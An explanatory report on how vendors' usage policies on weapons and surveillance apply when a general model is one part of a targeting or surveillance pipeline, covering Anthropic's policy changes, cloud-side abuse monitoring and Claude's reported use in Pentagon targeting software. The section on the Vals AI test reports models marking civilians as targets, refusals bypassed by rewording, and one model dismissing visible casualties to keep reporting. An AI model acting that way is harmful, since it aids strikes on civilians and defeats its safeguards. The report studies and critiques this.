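# AI usage policies on weapons and surveillance when a general model is only one component

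## How a general model ends up in a weapons or surveillance system

A general model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is an AI model built for many tasks rather than for one product. Many writers say "foundation model" instead, a term that the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) applies to models that learn from massive datasets to perform general tasks, such as producing text, images or audio. The vendor is the company that makes a general model and sells access to it or publishes it for download. Vendors publish rules, called usage policies or acceptable-use policies, on what people may do with their models, and the large vendors use theirs to forbid or limit work on weapons and surveillance.

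Usage policies are easiest to apply when one person asks a chatbot for help making a bomb. But armies and police forces often use a general model as one component of larger software, where it produces a summary, some code or a ranked list. The vendor sells text processing, another company builds the system, and an officer makes the formal decision. This makes it hard to say whether the vendor's policy covers the summary, and the vendor may never learn that its model wrote it.

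### Vendors, integrators and users

BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from a trade association of software companies, compares a model to an engine and the finished system to the car around it. A model has no buttons, screens or workflow of its own, and a company or agency that adds them for others is called an integrator. BSA gives peaceful examples, such as an integrator that puts a text model into office software, which a third company then uses to search its contracts. A defence contractor that puts the same model into intelligence software is also an integrator, and the army that buys the software is the final user.

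In Europe, the AI Act sets legal duties for part of this chain. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes how a vendor must tell integrators what its model can and cannot do, integrators must pass the limits on, and the final user must follow the instructions that come with the system. Teichmann expects logs to carry some information back to the model's maker. But the Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so for an army's targeting software, most of these duties have to come from the usage policy and the contract.

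Usage policies are older than general models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) finds that providers of public computers, websites and online platforms also use them, with uneven enforcement. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, dated 12 November 2026 in the copy archived by ConductAtlas, applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products. This includes customers who get access through a cloud company or an authorised reseller, and end users of other companies' products that contain Claude. Anthropic restricts uses, not industries, so an arms maker can be a customer if it follows the rules. When Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or slow, limit or end their access.

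Besides writing usage rules, a vendor trains its model to refuse some requests, screens requests and answers with classifiers, and monitors use. These safeguards do not match the policy exactly. Anthropic notes that a customer whose request is blocked has not necessarily broken the policy. A forbidden use can also consist of requests that no classifier would stop.

Governments may get their own terms. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authority if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. In negotiations over such terms, a "red line" is a use the vendor says it will not allow for any customer. "Any lawful use" is a contract term that lets a government customer use the model for whatever the law permits.

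### An invented pipeline in six steps

A weapons or surveillance pipeline is the chain of software, data and human decisions that leads from raw information to a strike, an arrest or a watch list. Much of the software is decision support, which finds, ranks or checks options and leaves the formal decision to a person. Decision-support systems have been in use since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Early ones relied on intricate decision trees, whereas newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes how military AI has similarly expanded from narrow tools for reading images to systems that combine data, support targeting and help with planning.

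Suppose that an army buys such a system from an integrator, which has built it from a general model and a separate vision system.

1. An engineer at the integrator uses the general model to write code that loads drone footage, radio intercepts and old reports into one store. The model never touches the data. The code goes on running long after the engineer has closed the session.
2. The model summarises intercepted messages, so that an analyst reads one page instead of several thousand messages.
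3. It extracts names and places from the messages and enters them in a database.
4. The vision system has found forty vehicles in aerial images. The general model compares each vehicle with the database and ranks the forty by likely importance.
5. An officer looks at the list and approves one vehicle as a target.
6. The model turns the officer's approval, typed in ordinary language, into a machine-readable order with coordinates and a time, in the format that a weapon's control software accepts.

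Several of the imaginary army's tasks have real counterparts. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) cites a defence contractor that advertised a platform for automatically generating targeting reports from public sources. The Brennan Center cites reports that the US military uses AI to propose, locate and rank targets, and that its Maven targeting software includes Claude. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists contracts including July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI for systems to help with planning, targeting and command. Khlaaf and colleagues criticise debate about the misuse of general models for focusing on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, when intelligence and targeting are the uses with the most evidence of deployment.

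Most of the requests in the pipeline would look ordinary on their own. Bank engineers also need loading code, and law firms extract names and places from documents every day. The final request is little more than a change of format, although a weapon acts on the result. The ranking request is different because, if the officer has time to study only the top three vehicles, the model's ranking determines which thirty-seven will get no human attention.

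The value of the officer's approval depends on what the officer can check. Suppose the model misreads a place name while filling the database, and the error moves a vehicle up the list. An officer who sees only the list cannot spot the mistake. The Brennan Center warns that foundation models produce false analysis in persuasive prose, which makes commanders more likely to accept it. It also cites media investigations in Gaza that found Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate targets recommended by AI, partly because analysts were under great pressure to approve them quickly. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that the best-known Israeli systems were not foundation models, so these findings are relevant to the officer's position but are not evidence about the reliability of Claude or GPT.

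An interior ministry could buy the same system, possibly without any change to the engineer's code. In this version, the loading code reads camera logs, phone records and location data from commercial brokers. As before, the model summarises intercepted messages and fills a database with names and places, but here the vision system matches faces from a demonstration and the model ranks the people it has matched. When an official approves one of them, the model converts the approval into an entry that border gates and police terminals can read. Some weeks later, an airport officer stops that person.

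In the strike, people get hurt at the end of the chain, but a surveillance system can do harm by the third step, because a searchable record of who met whom is an intrusion even if the ministry never puts anyone on a list. According to the Brennan Center, recreating people's movements and associations at scale from location data, social media posts and other traces is itself a threat to privacy and civil liberties. The center adds that the inferences can be wrong, for instance when software flags satire as a security threat.

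### Technical, contractual and informational distance

Technical distance is the number of steps between a model's output and the harm. In the strike, the loading code is many steps from the explosion, and the machine-readable order is right next to it. But the number of steps is a poor guide to how much the model contributed. A policy that drew the line by counting steps would forbid the format conversion before the ranking, even though a programmer could replace the conversion with a short script and the ranking shapes the choice of target.

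Contractual distance is the number of parties between the vendor and the user. It is shortest when the army signs with the vendor directly. It grows when the integrator buys access through a cloud company, and a reseller can add another party. Vendors try to extend their rules to everyone in the chain. Anthropic's undated *Commercial Terms of Service* allow a customer to build Claude into products for its own users, but require both the customer and those users to follow the usage policy. The customer must also answer reasonable questions about how it uses the service. Anthropic may suspend the customer if it reasonably believes that one of those users is breaking the rules. Anthropic's terms for US government buyers who order through a reseller repeat the requirement that customers and users follow the policy.

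On paper, then, the rule reaches the officer, who has no contract with Anthropic. In practice the vendor's leverage is over the integrator, and a suspension may cut off all of that integrator's customers at once. Extra parties can also weaken the duty. Anthropic (2024) asked customers only for "reasonable efforts" to make their own users comply in its terms of 19 March 2024 for Vertex AI, Google's platform for renting models, and it had to ask Google to carry out a suspension.

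Military buyers worry that a supplier could alter what a sovereign military is able to decide by changing its policies, updating the model or withdrawing service. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* describes this risk and proposes an architecture in which the state can replace the model and keeps authority over its use. This would protect a lawful operation if the vendor withdrew its support, but it would also weaken the vendor's ability to restrain an unlawful one.

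Informational distance concerns what the vendor can see. BSA argues that a model's developer generally cannot see how an integrator customises the model or how the final user employs it. Its members have an interest in that argument, since it supports lighter duties for developers, but the design of cloud services largely bears it out. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out other companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data protection* page explains that AWS copies each model into accounts the vendor cannot enter, so the vendor has no access to customers' prompts, the model's answers or the logs. Under Anthropic's 2024 terms for Vertex, the company similarly received data such as the volume of use, but not the content.

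Companies choose these arrangements and have changed them more than once. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, in an undated archived version, let the company keep and review prompts and answers for certain "Covered Models", overriding any promise to retain nothing. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was requiring every platform that offered Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share data with it. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that this removed the main reason for using Bedrock. Bedrock has since stopped sharing this data with Anthropic. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, in a version that covers the November 2026 model Fable 5.2, AWS keeps prompts and answers for these Fable models for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access.

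The cloud company now does some of the monitoring. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page describes automated checks against both the model vendor's usage policy and AWS's own rules. If the checks suggest a violation, AWS may ask the customer about its use and suspend a customer who does not reply. Google Cloud has a similar procedure, under which authorised Google employees may assess flagged prompts to some Anthropic and OpenAI models. Customers have serious reasons to resist letting more people see their data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* mentions firms bound by rules on who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports.

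Reading the prompts would not fully show a reviewer how the model is being used. Help Net Security gives the example of a stolen access key, where each request looks ordinary and the theft shows only in the traffic over time. The invented pipeline is harder to identify, because a reviewer who read the engineer's whole session might find only file formats, and could not tell whether the system belonged to an army, a ministry or a bank. The intercepted messages would reveal more, but a reviewer would still not know whether the summary was used in a briefing, a database or a strike.

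The three distances can vary independently. An army with a direct contract may run the model on a closed network where the vendor can't see how it is used, while a small integrator several contracts away may send every prompt through a cloud company's checks. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and run it without the vendor, who then can't inspect requests or close the user's account. The Partnership on AI observes that access through a vendor's or cloud company's servers gives model providers more direct ways to monitor and moderate use. In Teichmann's reading, the EU relaxes some duties for open models because the provider has given up control over later use. This fairly describes the provider's limits after release, but the provider chose to release the model.

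### The older question of dual-use parts

Governments had to deal with ordinary components ending up in weapons long before AI companies did. Export control law governs what may leave a country and who may receive it. It starts from control lists, which name the goods, software and technology that need a licence (a government permit) to be exported, either anywhere or to certain countries. The United States has one list for arms and another, the Commerce Control List, that covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Because these lists don't cover every item that could be misused, states add end-use controls, such as the US military end-use rule. Under these, an exporter needs a licence because of what the item is finally for (its end use) or who will receive it (its end user), even if the item is on no list. Lawmakers must then set a knowledge standard, which is how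 much the exporter must know or suspect before the duty applies. The US government can also remove the doubt by sending a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that a specific export now needs a licence.

In the 1970s, as Khlaaf and colleagues recount, the United States restricted exports of high-performance computers with the Soviet Union in mind. It also tightly controlled encryption, then loosened those controls in the 1990s after a long dispute. Different export rules may apply once a manufacturer builds a part into a larger product. Under the US de minimis rule, a foreign product is exempt from US control if its controlled US content is below a set share of its value, generally 25 percent according to Khlaaf and colleagues. Export law already reaches general models through contracts, since Anthropic forbids customers to provide access to its services for uses that US law prohibits.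 It is less clear whether the older tools suit a model's output. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that AI systems consist of familiar software and hardware, so restricting the parts would also restrict ordinary products, and that only what a system has learned from its data is distinctive. A threshold based on value is also little help when a model's output, such as a ranked list of forty vehicles, may cost a few cents to produce.

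## Published usage policies and the clause on weapon components

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has forbidden customers to use Claude to develop or operate "software or components" for weapons, with targeting given as an example. The wording applies to systems like the invented pipeline, in which Claude is one part and someone else supplies the weapon. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions of the policy, which took effect on 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026. Anthropic published the newest version on 8 October 2026, five weeks before it took effect.

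### How the weapons clause changed

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (September 2023) listed weapons among illegal or highly regulated goods and services. Users could not "design, market, help distribute or utilize" weapons, explosives or other systems designed to hurt or kill people. The clause reads more like a rule for arms dealers and bomb-makers than for armies, because the neighbouring entries concerned illegal substances, human trafficking and gambling, and it did not mention software. Read literally, though, it could also cover an officer who picks targets with Claude's help, since that officer is arguably using Claude to "utilize" a weapon.

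Anthropic's version of 6 June 2024 added producing and modifying weapons and dropped "utilize", so the clause covered making and selling weapons but no longer using them. ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development* preserves the wording of the September 2025 version as it stood in March 2026. By then Anthropic had added "weaponization and delivery processes", evasion of the controls on buying weapons, and the development of high-yield explosives and of biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had also removed marketing and distribution, and the clause still did not cover use.

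The wording of Anthropic's usage policy in early 2026 supported two readings. An integrator could have argued that software for ranking vehicles was neither a weapon nor a delivery process, and Anthropic could have replied that a targeting system was one of the "other systems designed to cause harm".

Anthropic's current text, headed "Effective November 12, 2026", leaves much less room for the integrator's argument. Customers may not "develop or operate software or components for the testing or operation of weapons". The examples given are targeting, fire control (aiming and releasing a weapon) and engagement (the attack itself). Anthropic also forbids fitting weapons to drones, vehicles and other unmanned platforms, and extends the older ban on designing and producing weapons to testing them and to retrofitted hardware. The word "operate" restores the coverage that "utilize" provided in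 2023 and applies it to software.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Verge, instead describes a wider weapons ban. If the weapons change is a clarification, anyone who ran targeting software on Claude before November 2026 was already breaking the rules. The older texts support the Chinese summary on this point, since neither the June 2024 clause nor the September 2025 clause mentioned operating weapons software, although the surveillance section did ban "battlefield management".

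Anthropic says that the update draws on misuse it saw over the past year, including in weapons development and surveillance. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) documents cases of this misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. According to IT之家, the company had found several attempts to use Claude to develop weapon guidance or control software. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what dangerous users could do with its models, describes an attack as a "kill chain" with six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Improving any step has usually required skilled analysts or engineers. If a model can replace that labour at a single step, a ban that covers only finished weapons misses much of what the model contributes.

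### How the surveillance section changed

Anthropic's surveillance rules named particular applications from the start. The 2023 policy forbade anyone to track a person's location, behaviour or communication without consent. A separate list for businesses ruled out gathering information to track or target people, and its examples were facial recognition, covert tracking, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications". Businesses also could not build law enforcement applications, except that US agencies could use Claude for back-office work, such as summarising documents, and for analysing data to find missing persons.

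In June 2024 Anthropic moved battlefield management into the rules for all users. It also extended the police exceptions to law enforcement organisations generally; the 2023 text had named only American ones. The same version bans inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data, building systems that infer people's emotions, and identifying content for a government to censor. Anthropic explained these three bans in *Updating our Usage Policy*. A year later, in *Usage policy update* (2025), the company said it had reworded the section because the list of police exceptions made it hard to tell which uses were permitted, and that the rewording did not change what customers could do.

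The November 2026 version goes further in three ways that affect components. The ban on tracking now covers "analysis of previously collected data" as well as live monitoring, so it applies even to a customer who works only from an archive. It also covers a person's property, movements and associations. Finally, customers may not "build, improve, or enhance" the surveillance capabilities of tools designed for forbidden surveillance, so the policy also applies to an engineer who writes code for such a tool but never sees anyone's data.

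The section still lists battlefield management as an example of tracking a person without consent. This is an odd place for it, because armies use battlefield management software to follow units, vehicles and supplies, few of which are a person or a person's property. An integrator could argue that tracking a hostile army's tanks falls outside the section, but Anthropic chose to name battlefield management, which suggests that such tracking is covered. The question has mattered less since November, when the weapons clause began to cover targeting separately.

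Anthropic also changed the exemptions, which now cover tracking that people have agreed to, aggregated or anonymised analysis, content moderation, authorised security research, journalism, and legal research by police and courts, as long as none of it serves a forbidden purpose. The list no longer includes the old permission for police to summarise documents. A police force can probably still have its training manuals summarised, but before summarising witness statements it would have to ask whether doing so counts as "monitoring in law enforcement investigations".

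### The six steps under the current text

The table shows how the November 2026 policy applies to the army's and the interior ministry's versions of the hypothetical pipeline, assuming that the customer has no special contract and that the integrator knows what the system is for.

| Step | Strike | Watch list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Writing the loading code | Breach if written for the targeting system; unclear if reused from a general product | Breach: improves a surveillance tool |
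| 2. Summarising intercepted messages | Breach if it follows particular people; otherwise unclear | Breach if it follows particular people; otherwise unclear |
| 3. Filling the database with names and places | Breach: builds files on people in order to surveil or harm them | Breach, for the same reason |
| 4. Ranking vehicles or people | Breach: targeting | Breach: suggests whom to investigate or detain |
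| 5. Human approval | Outside the policy, since no model acts | Outside the policy, since no model acts |
| 6. Converting the approval into an order or entry | Breach: operates weapons software | Unclear |

Ranking the vehicles is the easiest case to classify, because Anthropic lists targeting by name. Converting the officer's approval into a machine-readable order is nearly as easy. Anthropic judges software by its purpose, so both steps fall under the clause.

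The loading code shows the weakness of the same test. An engineer who writes it for the army's system is developing a component for targeting. But if the integrator wrote the code with Claude two years ago for a bank and now reuses it, Claude produced nothing for a weapon at the time, and the integrator may not need Claude again. The policy does not specify whose purpose counts, or at what date. Reused code raises the same problem in the ministry's version, but new code is a clearer breach there than in the army's, because connecting camera logs to phone records itself improves surveillance.

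How the policy applies to summaries of intercepted messages depends on what the analyst wants from them. If the analyst is following named people, summarizing their messages is monitoring of communications without consent. A summary of what a thousand messages reveal about food shortages in a town looks more like the aggregated analysis that Anthropic permits. The weapons clause adds little here unless the summary feeds directly into the targeting software. In the ministry's last step, the official has already decided and the model only writes the entry, so the model neither makes nor suggests a decision. But the entry helps border gates detect where a person goes, which Anthropic could treat as tracking.

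Human approval does not excuse a breach of the weapons rules. The rules differ for what Anthropic calls high-risk uses, such as lending, hiring and medical advice, where a customer may use Claude's recommendation if a qualified person reviews it and the individual concerned is told that AI was involved. Anthropic exempts much component work from those conditions, including internal summaries, analysis that is not the final recommendation, and carrying out a decision a person has already made. A bank can therefore have Claude summarise a loan file for internal use without meeting either condition. An army has no such exemption for equivalent work on a strike, because the weapons and surveillance bans apply first.

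Both sets of rules can apply to a drone. A customer may let Claude steer a drone near people if a qualified person can watch it and stop it at any time, and if a controller independent of the model enforces its operating limits. If the same drone carries a weapon, the customer is in breach regardless of who is watching, even if the navigation code is identical.

None of these bans has a knowledge standard like the one in export control law. Anthropic does not say how much a subcontractor must know or suspect about the final system before its work counts as a breach. However, Anthropic has lowered the level of certainty it needs before it acts. In 2023 it reserved the right to act if it "discovered" a violation, and in 2024 and 2025 if it "learned" of one. Now it need only suspect one, a change Rijo highlights. This makes it easier to act against an integrator whose requests look like parts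 of a targeting system, but it does not help when the requests look like ordinary data engineering and give Anthropic no reason for suspicion.

### Arms makers and government customers

The rules of November 2026 "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry", so a missile manufacturer can use Claude for payroll, translations or a canteen rota, but not for guidance software. Much of such a company's work falls between these cases, and the verbs in the weapons clause are broad. Scheduling a missile assembly line with Claude arguably helps to "produce" weapons, and writing up a firing trial arguably helps to "test" them. The restriction on marketing, however, has narrowed. Writing a sales brochure for a rifle broke the 2023 and June 2024 rules, whereas the current clause mentions only illegal sales and transfers.

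The exception for governments is older than the components clause and much wider. It is absent from the 2023 policy but appears in the 6 June 2024 version, and Anthropic has kept the wording since. On its face, the power to tailor restrictions lets Anthropic waive any rule in the policy, including the one on targeting, because the only condition is that Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate.

Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, in a copy from December 2025, gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what the company may allow "carefully selected government entities" to do. The exception does not lift the bans on the design or use of weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. At that date it applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier in Anthropic's scale of risk and safeguards. When choosing agencies,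 the company considers their legal powers, whether the model suits the task, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, democratic oversight, and the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic.

A contract of this kind would probably let the invented army use the model for summaries of foreign intercepts and perhaps for the database of names. Ranking targets and formatting the order would still be forbidden. The interior ministry would get no new permissions if it was watching its own population. But these limits appear in a help article, which the company can edit more easily than a signed contract, and the public can't check whether a given contract respects them.

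A company negotiating with a military buyer may also start from much narrower restrictions than those in its public policy. According to the Brennan Center, Anthropic sought a promise in its early 2026 dispute with the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude in weapons that can both identify and fire on targets. Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, objects that such red lines set a very low bar. By concentrating on fully autonomous weapons, companies draw attention away from the decision-support systems they are helping to build now, which select, identify, prioritise and validate targets. This is a good objection to negotiated red lines, but it has less force against Anthropic's public clause of November 2026, which covers targeting whether or not a person makes the final decision. An ordinary customer who ranks targets with Claude breaches that clause, though a government may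 be able to negotiate permission to do so.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI had a broader rule than Anthropic. Its usage policy forbade military and warfare uses as a category, along with weapons development. The company then deleted the military category but kept a ban on using its service to harm people or to develop or use weapons. As with Anthropic's industry clause, the rule now depended on the use rather than the customer, so an army could buy access for cyber defence or paperwork. The change left the rule less clear about components, because a ban on weapons use does not settle whether an army may have its intercepts summarised, as the ban on all military use had. OpenAI's version of October 2025 covered the development, procurement and use of weapons, including conventional ones, but did not name targeting software or components.

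Google's best-known commitment, in its AI principles of 2018, bound the company and not its customers. Google promised not to pursue weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose or implementation was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025. The weapons promise had already been a poor fit for components, since a general model's main purpose is not to injure people and a summary it writes facilitates a strike only indirectly. Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI, which applies to customers, banned tracking people without their consent in its December 2024 version but had no separate clause on conventional weapons.

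Meta's 2024 terms for its open-weight Llama models still excluded military and warfare uses, although in November of that year the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. xAI's much shorter policy of January 2025 forbade serious harm to human life and the development of biological weapons, chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction, but had no clause on targeting. The companies may have replaced these versions since. By comparison, Anthropic's 2026 text is unusually specific about components. Under a vaguer policy, an integrator would have to infer from a general ban on weapons or harm whether a ranked list of vehicles was acceptable.

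### Whether models refuse what the policies forbid

A usage policy binds the customer, but the model may still answer a request that the policy forbids. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (17 November 2026) tested this for targeting. Vals AI ran 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). It gave them narrow jobs inside a weapons system and did not ask them to decide on a strike.

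For one exercise, the researchers built a three-dimensional scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. They placed almost 200 camera views in it and asked models to mark targets in images from attack, bomber and observer drones. In a longer exercise, models looked at a series of drone images and reported whether people were visible. A strike followed each positive report, and the model then saw the result. In one variant, the model also chose where the drone went next. The last exercise used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. A US strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

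No classifier blocked a request, and the models rarely refused. When one did, rewording the request usually got an answer. In the drone images, models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated, and many marked the school in Minab. In the survey exercise, most models continued after seeing casualties. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations, and an image of the aftermath followed 20 of its reports. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that the scene appeared to contain casualties, added "that's fine, just report", and named the next location.

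The share of models that complied when asked directly is less certain than the general pattern. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, puts it at about half, which would be roughly seven of the fourteen. Vals AI's own summary, that models "usually complied" and seldom refused, suggests a higher share. Both can be right if several models refused some requests but answered most others, so that few complied every time but refusals were rare overall. Neither figure shows how well the models would work in a weapon, because Vals AI did not measure how accurately they picked targets, whether their choices complied with the laws of war, or how they would perform in actual US military work. Most of its drone scenes also used generated images.

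There are reasons for a model to answer such requests. Rescue teams also need software that finds people in drone footage, and a model that refused every aerial image with a person in it couldn't help them. A vendor with government customers may not want its model to refuse work that their contracts allow. But these reasons don't explain why a model should keep reporting people after its inputs show that strikes follow its reports, since the purpose is then clear.

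The results also fit where vendors have concentrated their safeguards. Vals AI observes that most misuse testing concerns cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that models have guardrails in those areas. In its usage policy, Anthropic mentions real-time safeguards "in select domains" and names programmes through which customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply to have them adjusted, but none for conventional weapons. A customer who breaks the clause on targeting may therefore meet no technical obstacle, and enforcement would depend on the vendor or the cloud company noticing the use afterwards.

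According to Vals AI, models typically refuse when someone asks them to make the strike decision itself. In practice, they therefore refuse roughly what the red line on fully autonomous weapons that Dorsey criticises would prohibit, and much less than Anthropic's clause on components prohibits. The test images showed soldiers, armoured vehicles and sometimes bodies. The engineer's loading code in the invented pipeline contains none of these, so there is little reason to expect a model to refuse to work on it.

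## Claude in the Pentagon's targeting software

The invented pipeline closely resembles one in the United States, where the military has used Claude inside software that helps it choose targets. Anthropic is the vendor, and the integrator is Palantir, a data analytics company and the lead contractor on the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses for intelligence analysis, surveillance and targeting. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over which uses their contract should forbid, and the resulting lawsuits revealed details that vendors and armies usually keep private.

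### How Claude reached military users

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, names Palantir as the partner that brought Claude Gov into classified military and intelligence work. In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed a direct agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years.

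According to Lin, once Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. For commercial customers, real-time safeguards sometimes intervene. The Pentagon's deployment had few safeguards beyond the model's training, and Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

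The Pentagon's policy was looser than the public one. By January 2026, the version that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In December 2025, Anthropic had stated on its public help page that its exceptions for governments did not lift the ban on using weapons. Yet in March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the contract with the main contractor clearly permitted Claude's use in "warfighting systems". Michael was referring to one operation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already confirmed that the company did not object to it. Readers of the help page could not have known that Anthropic accepted this use.

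### What the vision systems did and what Claude added

Maven grew out of a decade of work between the Pentagon and technology companies, and much of it is older than any military use of Claude. The Brennan Center describes a system that searches satellite images, drone and sensor data, social media and data brokers' files for people and objects of interest. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey date the use of machine vision in US targeting to 2021 and say it identified targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. This kind of software finds a vehicle or a building in an image. In 2024 Maven's algorithms reportedly recognised a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent of the time in snow. Those figures don't measure Claude's performance, though they are sometimes useful as a warning about AI in war.

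Claude works mainly on what the vision software and other sources have already produced. According to the Brennan Center, the military uses it to speed up target analysis, generate other intelligence and simulate battlefield scenarios. Shoker and Dorsey write that language models identified and prioritised targets in Iran. The Brennan Center adds that AI there reportedly also evaluates whether a strike would be legal. It attributes this and the other targeting tasks to AI in general, so it is unclear how many of them Claude performed.

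In the invented pipeline, Claude's reported work matches the steps in which the model summarises, compares and ranks. Language models and vision systems also go wrong differently. If a vision system mistakes a lorry for a tank, an officer may notice by looking at the picture. The officer has to go back to the intercepts and reports to discover that a language model gave a fluent but false reason for ranking the lorry first.

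### Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026 the US military attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Brennan Center cites reports that the military used Claude in the operation, and *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that it did so through Maven. Neither describes what Claude did. It might have ranked targets or summarised documents for planners, tasks with very different implications for a usage policy.

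More is known about Iran, where US strikes began on 28 February. The day before, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but the order gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The Internet Governance Project reports that the military used Claude in the attack. The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and maintains that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

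The published figures measure different things, and none isolates Claude's share. Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States credits its decision-support systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day, and that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, so either the systems proposed far more targets than the military hit or the higher rate lasted only for the opening days. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets struck in 96 hours, which gives some support to the second explanation. They add that Grok, xAI's general model, which the Pentagon has also built into Maven, generated 2,000 of those targets.

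The time officers spent checking each target is not public. At 1,000 targets a day, a single officer working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each, but many officers work in parallel, so the actual time was different. The Pentagon reportedly wants to reach 1,000 targets an hour, and unless the number of reviewers grows as fast, the time for each check will fall.

### What is known about the Minab strike

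The strike on the school in Minab, which Vals AI later used in its test, took place on 28 February. It killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff, and wounded at least 95. Woodcock and Dorsey wrote in mid-July that the Pentagon had still made no official statement about it.

The best-supported explanation so far is an out-of-date database. According to press reports, intelligence staff knew that parts of the military's target database relevant to Minab were old, and someone had raised concerns about the school's classification years earlier. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said in a Sky documentary that many facility records had gone years without review, although internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. The analyst said senior staff heard repeated warnings and considered the level of maintenance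 acceptable. This account comes from one person, and Woodcock and Dorsey treat it as an allegation.

AI's role is much less certain. Woodcock and Dorsey write that, according to press reports, AI systems "played a role in facilitating this operation". Their account does not establish whether any AI system selected the school, whether Claude, Grok or a vision system processed its record, what the approving officer saw, or whether anyone checked the entry. They argue that AI fed old intelligence into decisions faster than people could verify it. This is plausible given how Maven works, but they infer it from the system's general design, not from a record of this strike. Vals AI found that several models marked the school in satellite images, which shows that models can make this mistake but not whether one did in this strike.

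If Woodcock and Dorsey are right, the case poses a problem for any policy about components. A model that copied a false database entry into a ranked list would have worked correctly, so neither accuracy tests nor a vendor's review of its answers would have revealed the error.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The court record shows that the dispute over limits began before the Venezuela raid, although the Brennan Center places Anthropic's request for them after it. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a term allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and against mass surveillance of Americans. From December, Amodei and Michael exchanged drafts by email.

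On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's position general policy by instructing officials, in his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. ("Department of War" is now a secondary name for the Department of Defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).) Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. As Lin later pointed out, these threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

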